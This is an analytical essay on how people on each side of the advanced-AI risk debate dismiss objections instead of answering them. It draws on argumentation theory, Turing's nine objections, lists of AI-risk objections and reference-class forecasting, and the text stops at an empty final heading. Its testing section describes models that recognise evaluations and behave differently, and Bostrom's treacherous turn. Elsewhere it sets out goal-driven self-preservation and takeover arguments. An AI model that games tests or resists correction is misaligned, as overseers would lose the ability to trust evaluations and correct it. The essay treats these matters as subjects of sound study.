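# How Objections Are Dismissed in Arguments About Advanced AI

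## What is the difference between answering an objection and dismissing it?

People who build, study or write about AI disagree sharply about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human ability at most kinds of work. Some think it will probably bring catastrophe, some think it will probably go well, and others doubt it is coming soon, or at all. When someone objects to a claim in these arguments, a reply answers the objection if it gives a reason to doubt one of the objection's premises, its inference or its relevance. A reply dismisses the objection if it sets it aside without examining its content.

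Every side in this debate uses the same few kinds of dismissal: similar claims were wrong before, later progress will fix the problem, a disputed word means something else, or the critic has a stake in the outcome. These dismissals are sometimes reasonable. To judge one, a reader needs to know which claim is in dispute, and the main positions make different claims.

### Pessimists, optimists and capability sceptics

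Pessimists think that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe unless its development changes greatly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out their argument in three steps before looking for gaps in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). First, if people build superhuman systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. Second, their goals will probably be very bad for humans, since nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goals people want. Third, such systems would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly gathering power and resources. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025)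 illustrate the problem with goals using the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. They add that the mistake might be hard to correct, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, acquire resources and prevent changes to the goal.

Optimists think that advanced AI will probably go well, or that people can manage its dangers as they appear. One argument concerns the AI's goals. Grace points out that people's values differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse a ruler of the future than some other person. Training would then only have to get the AI's values close enough to human ones, though nobody knows how close that is. As an example of how well training can work, Grace notes that AI systems learn from examples what human faces look like and seldom leave out the nose. Another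 argument concerns containment. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) lays out, premise by premise, the version that the AI researcher Yann LeCun defended on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun expects powerful AI to emerge gradually. He argues that countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs, and that people will have their own AI assistants to screen out manipulation by hostile systems, much as a spam filter screens out junk mail.

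Capability sceptics doubt that AI has, or will soon have, the abilities that both of these groups discuss. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne collect several grounds for this doubt in *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper from January 2026. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate capacities, in which case "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. Making language models larger may never give them the ability to plan. Developers may run out of human writing to train on. They reply that the last two points matter more for the coming decades than for the coming millennia. They add that the danger does not require superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, because millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and of weapons might be enough.

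These positions concern different questions. Cappelen and colleagues reduce the pessimist's case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The capability sceptic denies the first premise. The optimist can accept it and deny the second, either because the systems' goals will be harmless or because people will detect and disable the dangerous ones. A graph of rising test scores is therefore a relevant reply to the sceptic but not to the optimist, who may agree that AI is becoming more powerful. Evidence that companies cannot fully control their present models is relevant to the optimist's claim, but it doesn't bear on whether AI will become extremely powerful.

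Koçak and colleagues extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk from the podcast's interviews and had language models compare each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one. In the average conflicting pair, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned what causes what, and 26% concerned forecasts. Present facts accounted for 19%, although they made up 39% of the premises. The guests of a single interviewer are a narrow sample. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. A pessimist who answered LeCun by asking whether he cared about human survival would be addressing a point he does not dispute.

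### Three places to attack an argument

Most arguments about the future are defeasible, meaning that they give good support to a conclusion but new information can overturn it even when every premise is true. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains the idea with swans. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to believe that all swans are white. Then an ornithologist called Herbert reports that some are not. His report is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that the conclusion is false. Next Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that Herbert's report gave, but it doesn't deny that he made the report. Nor does it give a reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent man may be right by accident. The original reason for thinking that all swans are white then counts again.

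Rebuttal works in both directions, while undercutting works in only one. If Jones says that it is raining and Smith, who is equally reliable, says that it is not, each statement is a reason against the other, and Pollock advises believing neither. In the undercutting example, Simon's remark weakens Herbert's testimony about swans, but that testimony has no effect on Simon's remark.

An arguer can also attack a premise. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013), a tutorial on a formal model of argument, gives the example of someone who reasons that John was in London this morning because he was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London. Nobody can fault the inference, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which is a reason to doubt that John was in Holland Park. John then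 turns out to be a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park, and Jan is his friend. This undercuts the argument from Jan's testimony, because it is a reason to stop relying on his word.

In *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, Walton (2009) writes that logic textbooks commonly list an argument's premise, inference and conclusion as the three targets of an objection. He adds the charge of irrelevance, which denies that the argument helps to settle the question under discussion but does not challenge the argument itself.

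### "We will test it before we release it"

Suppose that a pessimist has given the basic case and an optimist objects: "We will test the system before we release it." Like most remarks in conversation, this leaves part of the argument unspoken. (Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the conclusions in their podcast material.) Spelled out, it might run as follows:

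1. Developers will test each powerful system for dangerous behaviour before they release it.
2. They will hold back any system that fails.
3. So the systems that they release will be safe.

The step to 3 can fail, because a system that passes a test may still do harm later. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence before it could threaten anyone. They quote a short version from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says "don't build one" is the way to deal with a doomsday computer.

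A pessimist can attack the objection's premises. On premise 1, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that outside safety testing before release depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. One interviewee said this dependence leads to short testing windows and limited access to the models. This is a reason to doubt that testing will be as thorough as the objection requires, unless outside testers gain a right to enough time and access. On premise 2, Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause in AI development that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. They doubt that laboratories will show more restraint when more money is at stake. This evidence is weaker, because refusing a general pause is different from releasing a system that has failed a safety test.

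Even if both premises are true, a pessimist can still undercut the inference. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Imagine a test that catches 90 out of 100 dangerous systems. If 80 of those 90 learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 10, and a dangerous system will usually pass. The extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. A simpler challenge to the inference is that, as Axios reported, many leading models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the tests no longer measure their abilities properly.

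Each finding weakens the case for thinking a given system safe, as Simon's remark weakened Herbert's report, but neither shows that the system is dangerous. How much they weaken it depends on how often models behave well only because they have noticed a test, and the press release gives no figure for that. An optimist can answer that if testers can build evaluations that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, the undercutter fails and a pass becomes good evidence again.

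To rebut the optimist's argument from testing, the pessimist would need evidence that released systems will do great harm whatever the test results. The basic case from goals and power is an attempt to supply that evidence. But if the argument from testing is good, it counts equally against the basic case. The two sides then have to compare the strength of their arguments, and neither can win by restating its own.

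The pessimist might also reply, "You are naive," or "People always say that." Both replies express a low opinion of the objection, and neither mentions testing. The charge of naivety resembles Simon's attack on Herbert, but the swan argument relied on Herbert's word, so his competence was part of the evidence. The optimist has asked nobody to take anything on trust, and a naive person can describe a sound testing scheme. If the optimist had said, "I have run these tests for years, and I assure you that they work," the optimist's competence and honesty would matter, and an attack on either would engage with the objection. "People always say that" would apply equally well to a bridge that engineers had tested properly. It could engage with the objection if the speaker added which people had said it, about which technologies, and how often the tests had failed.

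Optimists dismiss objections in the same two ways. When a pessimist objects that a model may behave differently after release, an optimist may reply that this is science fiction, or that people have always predicted the end of the world. Neither reply addresses the evidence that some models detect when they are being tested.

### Engaging, being right and being justified

Whether a reply engages with an objection is separate from whether the reply is true. "No company tests its models before release" is false, but it engages with the testing objection because it contradicts premise 1. "You are naive" may be true, but it doesn't address any part of the objection. Walton defines a rebuttal as an argument directed against another argument and a refutation as a rebuttal that succeeds, so a reply can engage with an argument without refuting it. Showing that a reply addresses the right premise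 establishes only that the reply is worth checking.

Nobody has time to examine every objection, and a person with strong independent grounds for a conclusion can sometimes reasonably dismiss an argument against it unread. Physicists treat designs for perpetual motion machines this way. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to such a machine. If the comparison is right, a pessimist could reject the next testing scheme without finding its flaw. But the comparison is a premise in Yampolskiy's argument, and an optimist such as LeCun, who expects people to recover from failures and correct them, has no reason to grant it. The dismissal could be reasonable for someone with good grounds for the comparison, but a listener without those grounds learns only what the speaker believes, not whether the tests would work.

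A similar limit applies to pointing out that someone else has dismissed an objection. Suppose a pessimist argues, "The people who trust testing are naive, so testing will not keep us safe." An optimist can correctly call this an *ad hominem* fallacy, an attack on the person in place of the argument. But if the optimist then concludes that testing will keep everyone safe, the optimist commits what logicians call the argument from fallacy. In Pollock's terms, exposing a fallacy undercuts an argument by showing that its reasons do not support its conclusion. The conclusion may still have other support, and on Pollock's account one undefeated argument is enough to justify it. The evidence that some models recognise tests might provide such support here, since it does not depend on anyone being naive. Grace makes a similar allowance when listing gaps in the pessimist's case, by which Grace means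 places where the argument is incomplete, and accepts that other writers may already have filled some of them.

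## Who has catalogued these replies before, and how can they be sorted?

Writers have collected and answered objections to machine intelligence since the first electronic computers. The best-known early list is by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950). He asked whether machines can think and proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He then stated nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine and responded to each.

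### Turing's nine objections

Four of the nine objections are about something machines supposedly lack. According to the theological objection, thinking requires an immortal soul, which God has given only to people. Turing replied that God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine. In the argument from consciousness, Professor Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by the strictest version of this standard, nobody could know that other people think. A third objection is that no machine will ever do certain things, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which could store very little. The fourth comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical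 computer, could not originate anything. Turing thought her conclusion was fair given the evidence she had, but that it didn't prove anything about machines in general. He added that machines often surprised him.

Three more objections concern how minds and machines work. Results in mathematical logic, such as Gödel's theorem, show that any given computer will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. Another objection is that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in separate steps. Turing thought a computer could imitate a continuous process closely enough to fool the interrogator. Some people argued that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules tells them what to do in every situation. Turing answered that they were confusing rules people choose to follow with laws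 of nature that govern people's bodies.

Turing took the objection from extrasensory perception seriously because he believed that the evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. He proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room".

The remaining objection, which Turing called "Heads in the Sand", holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that they are impossible. He declined to refute it and said that consolation would be more appropriate. This dismissal is reasonable, since the dreadfulness of an outcome is no evidence that it cannot happen.

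Turing arranged the objections by subject, such as religion, mathematics and biology. This helps readers find the answer to a particular objection, but it hides differences between the answers. For instance, Turing first argued against the theological objection on its own terms, then added that theological arguments had often failed before, as when people quoted the Bible against Copernicus. Unlike the first answer, the second doesn't depend on what the objection claims, so it would apply equally to any theological argument, good or bad.

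### Replies that shut out the critic

The philosopher Peter Suber (1987), in *Logical rudeness*, used the term for responses that spare a person from addressing a criticism directly. He sorted them by how they avoid the criticism, whatever its subject. *Logical Rudeness*, Pw201's entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes his main types. The most common is to apply a theory of error or insanity to anyone who disagrees. Another is to treat the criticism as behaviour to be explained rather than an argument to be answered. In each type, the person replying takes the excuse for not answering from the theory being criticised.

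In *Discovering Logical Rudeness*, Mark Pilgrim, a former student of Suber's, gives the example of philosophers who believe that thinking is a disease. Any argument against them involves thinking, so they can treat it as another symptom. Pilgrim contrasts them with Kant, who tried to displace earlier philosophers but whose system left later ones free to argue against it. Suber did not think that rudeness made a theory false. According to Pw201, he also held that ignoring opponents because they are rude is itself rude.

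Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a prominent pessimist, widened the term "logical rudeness" to cover other conduct that spoils an argument. His own *Logical Rudeness* (Yudkowsky, 2010) recalls someone who expected to build human-level AI within five years and saw no need to work on its safety. This person first argued that all AIs are automatically ethical. When Yudkowsky made headway against that, the person argued instead that safety was clearly too hard, since Yudkowsky's institute had not solved it, and later switched back. Either defence could be examined as an argument, but the person was at fault for switching between them without conceding anything. The defences also conflict, because if every AI is automatically ethical, making an ethical one is easy.

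A few weeks later, Yudkowsky (2010) published *Conversation Halters*, a list of ten replies that cut off debate. They include appeals to humility, permanent unknowability ("no one can know"), equality, and common guilt ("everyone is irrational now and then"). People may also declare a matter private or a question of personal freedom, or call definitions arbitrary or assumptions inescapable. The last two are appeals to unquestionable authority and to absolute certainty. Yudkowsky accepted that stopping can be right when the evidence is overwhelming, when the advocates of a very improbable claim have repeatedly failed to support it, or when time runs out, but he wrote that people should then state their reason openly.

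One reader commented on the post that people mostly use these phrases to escape an argument that is going nowhere, and that someone who hears them often should consider whether the fault is their own. This points to a difficulty with sorting replies by their effect on a conversation, because the effect depends on the people as well as the words. "Nobody can know when superintelligence will arrive" may be an attempt to change the subject, but it is also a claim about forecasting that may be correct.

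### Lists of replies to warnings about AI

Warnings about advanced AI are objections to the way it is now being built, so responses to them count as replies to objections. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, collected such replies in a chapter of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes his division of them into denial, deflection and instant solutions. In denial, people claim that there is no real problem. In deflection, they accept the problem but argue against trying to solve it, because it is unsolvable, because other things matter more, or because it is best not to mention it. In the third kind of reply, they offer a quick solution, such as keeping the AI in a box. Russell grants that some denials have substance and that some of the quick solutions come close to the central problem.

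Denial is a very broad class. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the chapter, Russell includes the argument that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will. He also includes an argument from Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired*, who, like the capability sceptics, doubts that "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning. The first argument depends on whether future machines will resemble past ones, and Kelly's depends on whether comparing intelligence requires a single scale. Russell answers Kelly by pointing out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, yet survive only because humans let them.

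Yampolskiy's own survey sorts objections to AI risk into six categories: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. It is the fullest of these lists, with thirteen objections under the technical heading alone. Yampolskiy answers most of them in a few sentences each. But the categories separate replies that work in the same way. "Superintelligence is too far off" comes under priorities, "safety work cannot be done today" under AI safety, and "ordinary research will solve the problem automatically" under miscellaneous, though all three depend on what will happen later. The technical heading also groups different kinds of reply, such as "we can always turn it off", which proposes a remedy, and "AI doesn't exist", which rests on calling today's systems mere statistics.

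Yampolskiy also sorts the sceptics into non-experts, experts in the wrong field, professional sceptics, people who have not read the literature, people who know only weak versions of the argument, and people with a conflict of interest or a bias. He calls them smart and ethical, but the list has no group for critics who know the best arguments and have found a real flaw in them. A pessimist who relied on this list alone could explain why every critic disagrees without answering any of their arguments, which is the conduct Suber described.

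Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted scepticism "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" come closer to describing how a reply works, but to use them a reader has to assume that the reply is mistaken. The first heading includes a forecast by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expects that AI systems will fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will learn from the lesser failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that this is "not necessarily true", since nobody knows how a system might fail. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not show that Shah's forecast rests on an illusion.

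### Whose errors the lists record

Turing listed objections from people who doubted what machines could do, while Russell and Yampolskiy list replies from people who doubt the danger. All three were defending a position, so they had no duty to list pessimists' errors. But someone who learned about dismissals from these lists would learn to spot them mainly in optimists and capability sceptics.

Sceptics have made lists too. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski, one of Yampolskiy's sources, gives his arguments against the pessimists titles such as "Einstein's Cat" and "Emus", but he does not catalogue how pessimists reply to objections. Yampolskiy names eight of these arguments, calls them too weak to be worth describing, and suggests that their names hint at their quality. He adds that other writers have answered them. An odd title is no evidence against an argument, but referring readers to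 an answer elsewhere is a fair way to save space if the answer is good.

The pessimists' catalogues also supply examples from their own side. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy warn sceptics against using the past to predict the future of AI, but then rely on the past themselves when they argue against confidence about what is impossible, because much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. When sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he first disputes this, which engages with the claim. He then says that it would be irrelevant even if it were correct, because truth is not decided by vote. If expert agreement counts as evidence when it supports pessimists, it is also some evidence when it supports sceptics, though how much depends on what the experts have studied.

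### Seven kinds of reply

Sorting replies by what they attack avoids both difficulties. The same categories apply to either camp, and their names indicate what the listener should check without implying that a reply succeeds or fails.

| What the reply attacks | An optimist's example | A pessimist's example |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to past claims | Etzioni: people have feared every new technology | Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy: AI now does "impossible" things |
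| Timing | Shah: people will learn from smaller failures first | Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy: self-improving AI could appear suddenly |
| Wording | Kelly: "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Yampolskiy: computer viruses are already weak, malevolent AIs |
| Author or effects | Zuckerberg: opposing AI means opposing safer cars | Russell: "tribalism" explains a report's denial |
| Standard of proof | Ng: the future is too uncertain for such concerns | Yampolskiy: developers must show that their AI is safe |
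| Contrary evidence | Etzioni: the surveyed experts see no threat | Yampolskiy: a majority of researchers cannot settle facts |
| The critic's right to be heard | Unnamed critics: safety researchers do not write code | Yampolskiy: most AI experts are not safety experts |

Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI when he made these remarks, Mark Zuckerberg heads Facebook's parent company, and Andrew Ng is an AI researcher. A capability sceptic could use the replies from Ng and Kelly equally well.

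Replies of the same kind can differ greatly in quality. Shah's forecast addresses the pessimist's argument because it gives a reason to doubt that the first serious failure would be the last. A bare promise that future researchers will think of something also concerns timing, but gives no such reason. Russell's remark about tribalism refers to a report that said superhuman robots were probably not possible. He had already pointed out that the report gave no evidence, which was enough to make its claim a weak objection, so his guess about the motives behind it added nothing.

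Attacks on an author are easy to confuse with attacks on a critic's right to be heard, since both concern a person. A listener who is told that a researcher has money at stake can still examine the researcher's argument, but someone who says that only programmers may judge AI risk is claiming that other people's arguments need no answer. Yampolskiy replies that a person can understand the danger of a pandemic without working in a laboratory.

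A remark can also belong to two kinds. Etzioni wrote that every new technology has scared people since weavers threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and that fear fills the gap when people do not know what a technology will do to them. The first claim compares the warning about AI with past warnings, while the second is about the people who give it. Russell answers only the second, by naming Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who all raised concerns and understood computing. To answer the first, a pessimist would have to compare AI with the earlier technologies or show that some of the earlier fears were justified.

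Etzioni's reading of an expert survey combines three kinds of dismissal. According to MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he took answers of "more than 25 years" to mean "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. This explains away contrary evidence by treating 25 years as too far off to matter and by using a phrase, "foreseeable horizon", that the experts had not used. The article replies that the same figures would support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". It also asks whether people should ignore a catastrophe merely because most experts expect it in more than 25 years.

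## When do past mistakes count against a new claim about AI?

In his remark about weavers and looms, Etzioni compares AI to earlier inventions. Most of the fears about those inventions did not come true, so fears about AI probably won't either. Pessimists reason in the same way when they point out that experts have called things impossible shortly before somebody did them. Both sides use the record of earlier cases to estimate how likely something new is.

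*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) distinguishes two ways of making a forecast. A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the details of the case itself, including the plan, the people and the foreseeable obstacles. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets most of those details aside and asks how similar cases turned out. The similar cases are the reference class, and the share of them that ended in a given way is the base rate. Kahneman and Lovallo found that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics about past cases.

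### Why base rates beat detailed plans

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that, after about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox also rated their team slightly below average, although his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

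Kahneman calls the accuracy of that base rate a fluke and defends the outside view on general grounds. A plan leaves out events that nobody foresees, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials. Each is unlikely, but there are many of them. If a project faces twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64%, even though the planners would be right not to expect any particular one. The record of past projects already reflects such mishaps, so a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to list them.

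The same pattern appears wherever people do similar things often. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which they said was when they had usually finished in the past. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg assembled a database of past results for large building projects. According to Jason Collins's *The outside view*, forecasters typically overestimate demand for new railways by 51%, and planners have used Flyvbjerg's data to correct the cost estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail.

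A base rate is a starting estimate, to be adjusted for the details of the case. Econlib quotes an example from the book *Superforecasting* about guessing whether a particular family owns a pet. A good forecaster starts with the share of American households that own one, 62%, then raises or lowers that estimate based on what is known about the family.

### One case belongs to many classes

Every case belongs to more than one class. Suppose a firm that finished its last three projects early is about to build a railway through mountains. The project is a railway, a mountain railway and a job by that firm, and the average delay may be different for each. The members of a narrower class resemble the case more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only the case itself. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued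 in 2007 that it arises for every main account of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency.

Someone who forecasts delays on thousands of railways can test which way of grouping the railways has given the best predictions. Nobody can run that test for superhuman AI, because there are no earlier cases to check against. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that existential risk from AI has no reference class.

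Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that no past situation is similar enough to AI to permit an outside view, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result should be. Hanson nevertheless proposed collecting predictions of events that the predictor thought resembled nothing before them, and seeing how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what that class would show, and asked why he didn't instead use technology predictions, or predictions by people whose names end in "N".

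Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones. This is a fair point against Yudkowsky, since the textbook team would also have said its case was different. But the textbook team had a record of other textbook teams to compare itself with, and Hanson's proposed class is not as obviously connected to AI.

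Five years later the disagreement had produced three rival classes, which Yudkowsky (2010) described in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A LessWrong user called taw placed the expectation of a "Singularity", a sudden transformation of the world by AI, among beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put their success rate at 0%. Hanson placed it among changes in the speed of growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated from these to a next stage that would double every one or two weeks. Yudkowsky himself proposed the class of fundamental changes in how things get designed, whose other members are the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

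Of the three reference classes, one implies no transformation, another a very rapid change across the whole economy, and the third something as drastic as the origin of life. Yudkowsky pointed out that whichever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the matching class. He calls arguing back and forth with rival classes "reference class tennis", and would rather reason about causes, even if that yields only vague predictions.

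### "People were afraid of coffee too"

The loosest version of the outside view relies on a single case. For example, some people argue that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee, and coffee turned out to be safe. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger from AI seriously, has often heard this argument from people he respects and has tried to find an interpretation that makes it work.

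Taken literally, a mistaken worry about something else is no evidence that a worry about AI is mistaken. Alexander compares this argument to reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish too.

The speaker may be relying on a general rule, such as that most technologies turn out well. But people also cite overpopulation and global cooling when they make this argument, and neither is a technology. The rule might instead be that prophecies of doom always fail. Alexander answers that those who warned of overpopulation predicted many deaths, not human extinction, and that mass deaths have happened, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. This refutes the broad rule but not the narrower one that no prophecy of human extinction has yet come true. The narrower rule fits the pessimist's claim better, though there is a special reason to distrust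 it, discussed below.

Alexander also considers whether the coffee story is meant to encourage humility. It shows that people who were sure of a danger have been wrong. That refutes anyone who claims complete certainty, but few people do. One example gives everyone else no reason to think the danger less likely, just as hearing that somebody once won the lottery is no reason to be more hopeful about a ticket.

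On another reading, the coffee example is meant to remind listeners of other false alarms, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games, so that they conclude people worry too much. But listeners could as easily remember tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, about which people worried too little. To support the conclusion, the speaker would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. marcel2, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise found no dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe, and proposed that someone fund one. It would record, among other things, whether several people working on the technology had thought it dangerous.

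On the most favourable reading, the false alarm about coffee is one small piece of evidence among many, and its value depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose 90% of alarms are false in one world and 10% in another. If the speaker had picked one alarm at random and it proved false, that would favour the first world by nine to one. But people who bring up coffee have nearly always gone looking for a false alarm. If hundreds of alarms have been raised, they would find a false one in either world, so finding it is not evidence of which world we are in.

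Counting false alarms is hard because many alarms were partly right. Alexander's readers pointed out that kings and queens feared coffee houses would breed revolution, and that people did organise there before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. Whether that alarm counts as false depends on whether it was about health or revolution. A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If an engineer says that a dam is about to burst and the town reinforces it, the dam holds, and someone counting carelessly would record a false alarm.

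Other warnings don't say when they should come true. *AI Doomerism in 1879* describes a dialogue from that year in which a character, Theophrastus, fears that machines will outdo people at manual labour, then at intellectual labour, and will finally supersede them. Someone compiling a list of failed predictions in 1950 might have included this one. Today the fear about intellectual labour looks less foolish, and whether machines will supersede people is still an open question.

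Time passing without a disaster counts against a warning, but only to the extent that the person who gave it expected the disaster by now. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a disaster will occur within a hundred years and thinks it equally likely in any of them. After ten years without one, they should still be about 89% sure, and after ninety, about 47%. So an optimist who says that pessimists have been predicting disaster for years needs to say when those pessimists expected it. Someone who named a year that has passed was wrong and should lose some credibility, but a prediction of disaster "at some point this century" has hardly been tested.

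### Humans as the precedent

Pessimists use single cases too. Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander found this a useful warning against declaring superintelligence impossible, until he noticed that it has the same form as the coffee argument. It reasons that because people wrongly called one thing impossible, they may be wrong about superintelligence too. Counterexamples are easy to find, such as perpetual motion, which people correctly called impossible.

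Pessimists most often cite the rise of humans as a precedent. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, quotes Nick Bostrom's version, in which the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. This argument from past cases is stronger than the one about coffee because it comes with a reason. If humans gained their power over other animals through intelligence, then something more intelligent might gain the same power over humans.

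But the reference class could include many species besides humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. If the relevant class is "species that were cleverer than the species around them", most of its members drove no other species to extinction. A pessimist who counts only humans has to explain what humans had that the other clever species lacked, and why AI would have it.

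### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff quantified this dispute by gathering every reference class he could find for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of superhuman ability. He used each one to calculate a prior, the probability to start from before considering arguments specific to AI. His priors for human extinction by 2070 range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives his results for the fifty years after such an AGI appears.

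| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered disease | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Past inventions that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Present AI systems | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
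| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | nearly 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

The range is wide largely because it depends on decisions that no data could settle. About half of the large animal species alive before humans spread across the world died out soon after humans arrived, as did 67% of the genera (groups of related species). Freitas-Groff considers these figures as they stand, but he also divides them among all eight species of great ape because, as far as he knows, the other seven caused no extinctions. This lowers 50% to about 6%. Dividing it among some 450 species of primate instead lowers it to about 0.1%. Carlsmith's remark about the mice therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of eight or of several hundred, depending on how many animals one regards as clever.

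He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. If it changed the world at the pace of a biological species, fifty years would be too short for extinctions like those humans caused, and the estimates based on humans would drop to zero. If its pace depended on how much computing it did, the full figures would apply. He gave the two assumptions equal weight.

Even the choice of average matters. Freitas-Groff gives two averages for fifty years across all the classes. The ordinary weighted average is about 3.8%. The geometric mean, which the larger figures affect much less, is about 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower.

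Among the precedents, only the large animals that humans wiped out give a chance of extinction in the middle or upper range of percentages, so a pessimist who starts from even odds of extinction is relying on that one precedent or on other kinds of argument. But a lower chance would still be serious, since few people would board an aircraft with a 3.8% chance of crashing. Freitas-Groff concludes that the danger is not a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action because of a minute chance of an enormous loss.

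He also used the classes to estimate what share of the resources now available to humans an AGI would come to control, and got priors from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. No past technology killed everyone, but some transformed the world, and humans and their organisations have taken over a large part of it. An optimist can therefore cite this record against a prediction of extinction, but it is weaker evidence against a permanent loss of control, which pessimists also count as an existential catastrophe.

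### Counting past inventions

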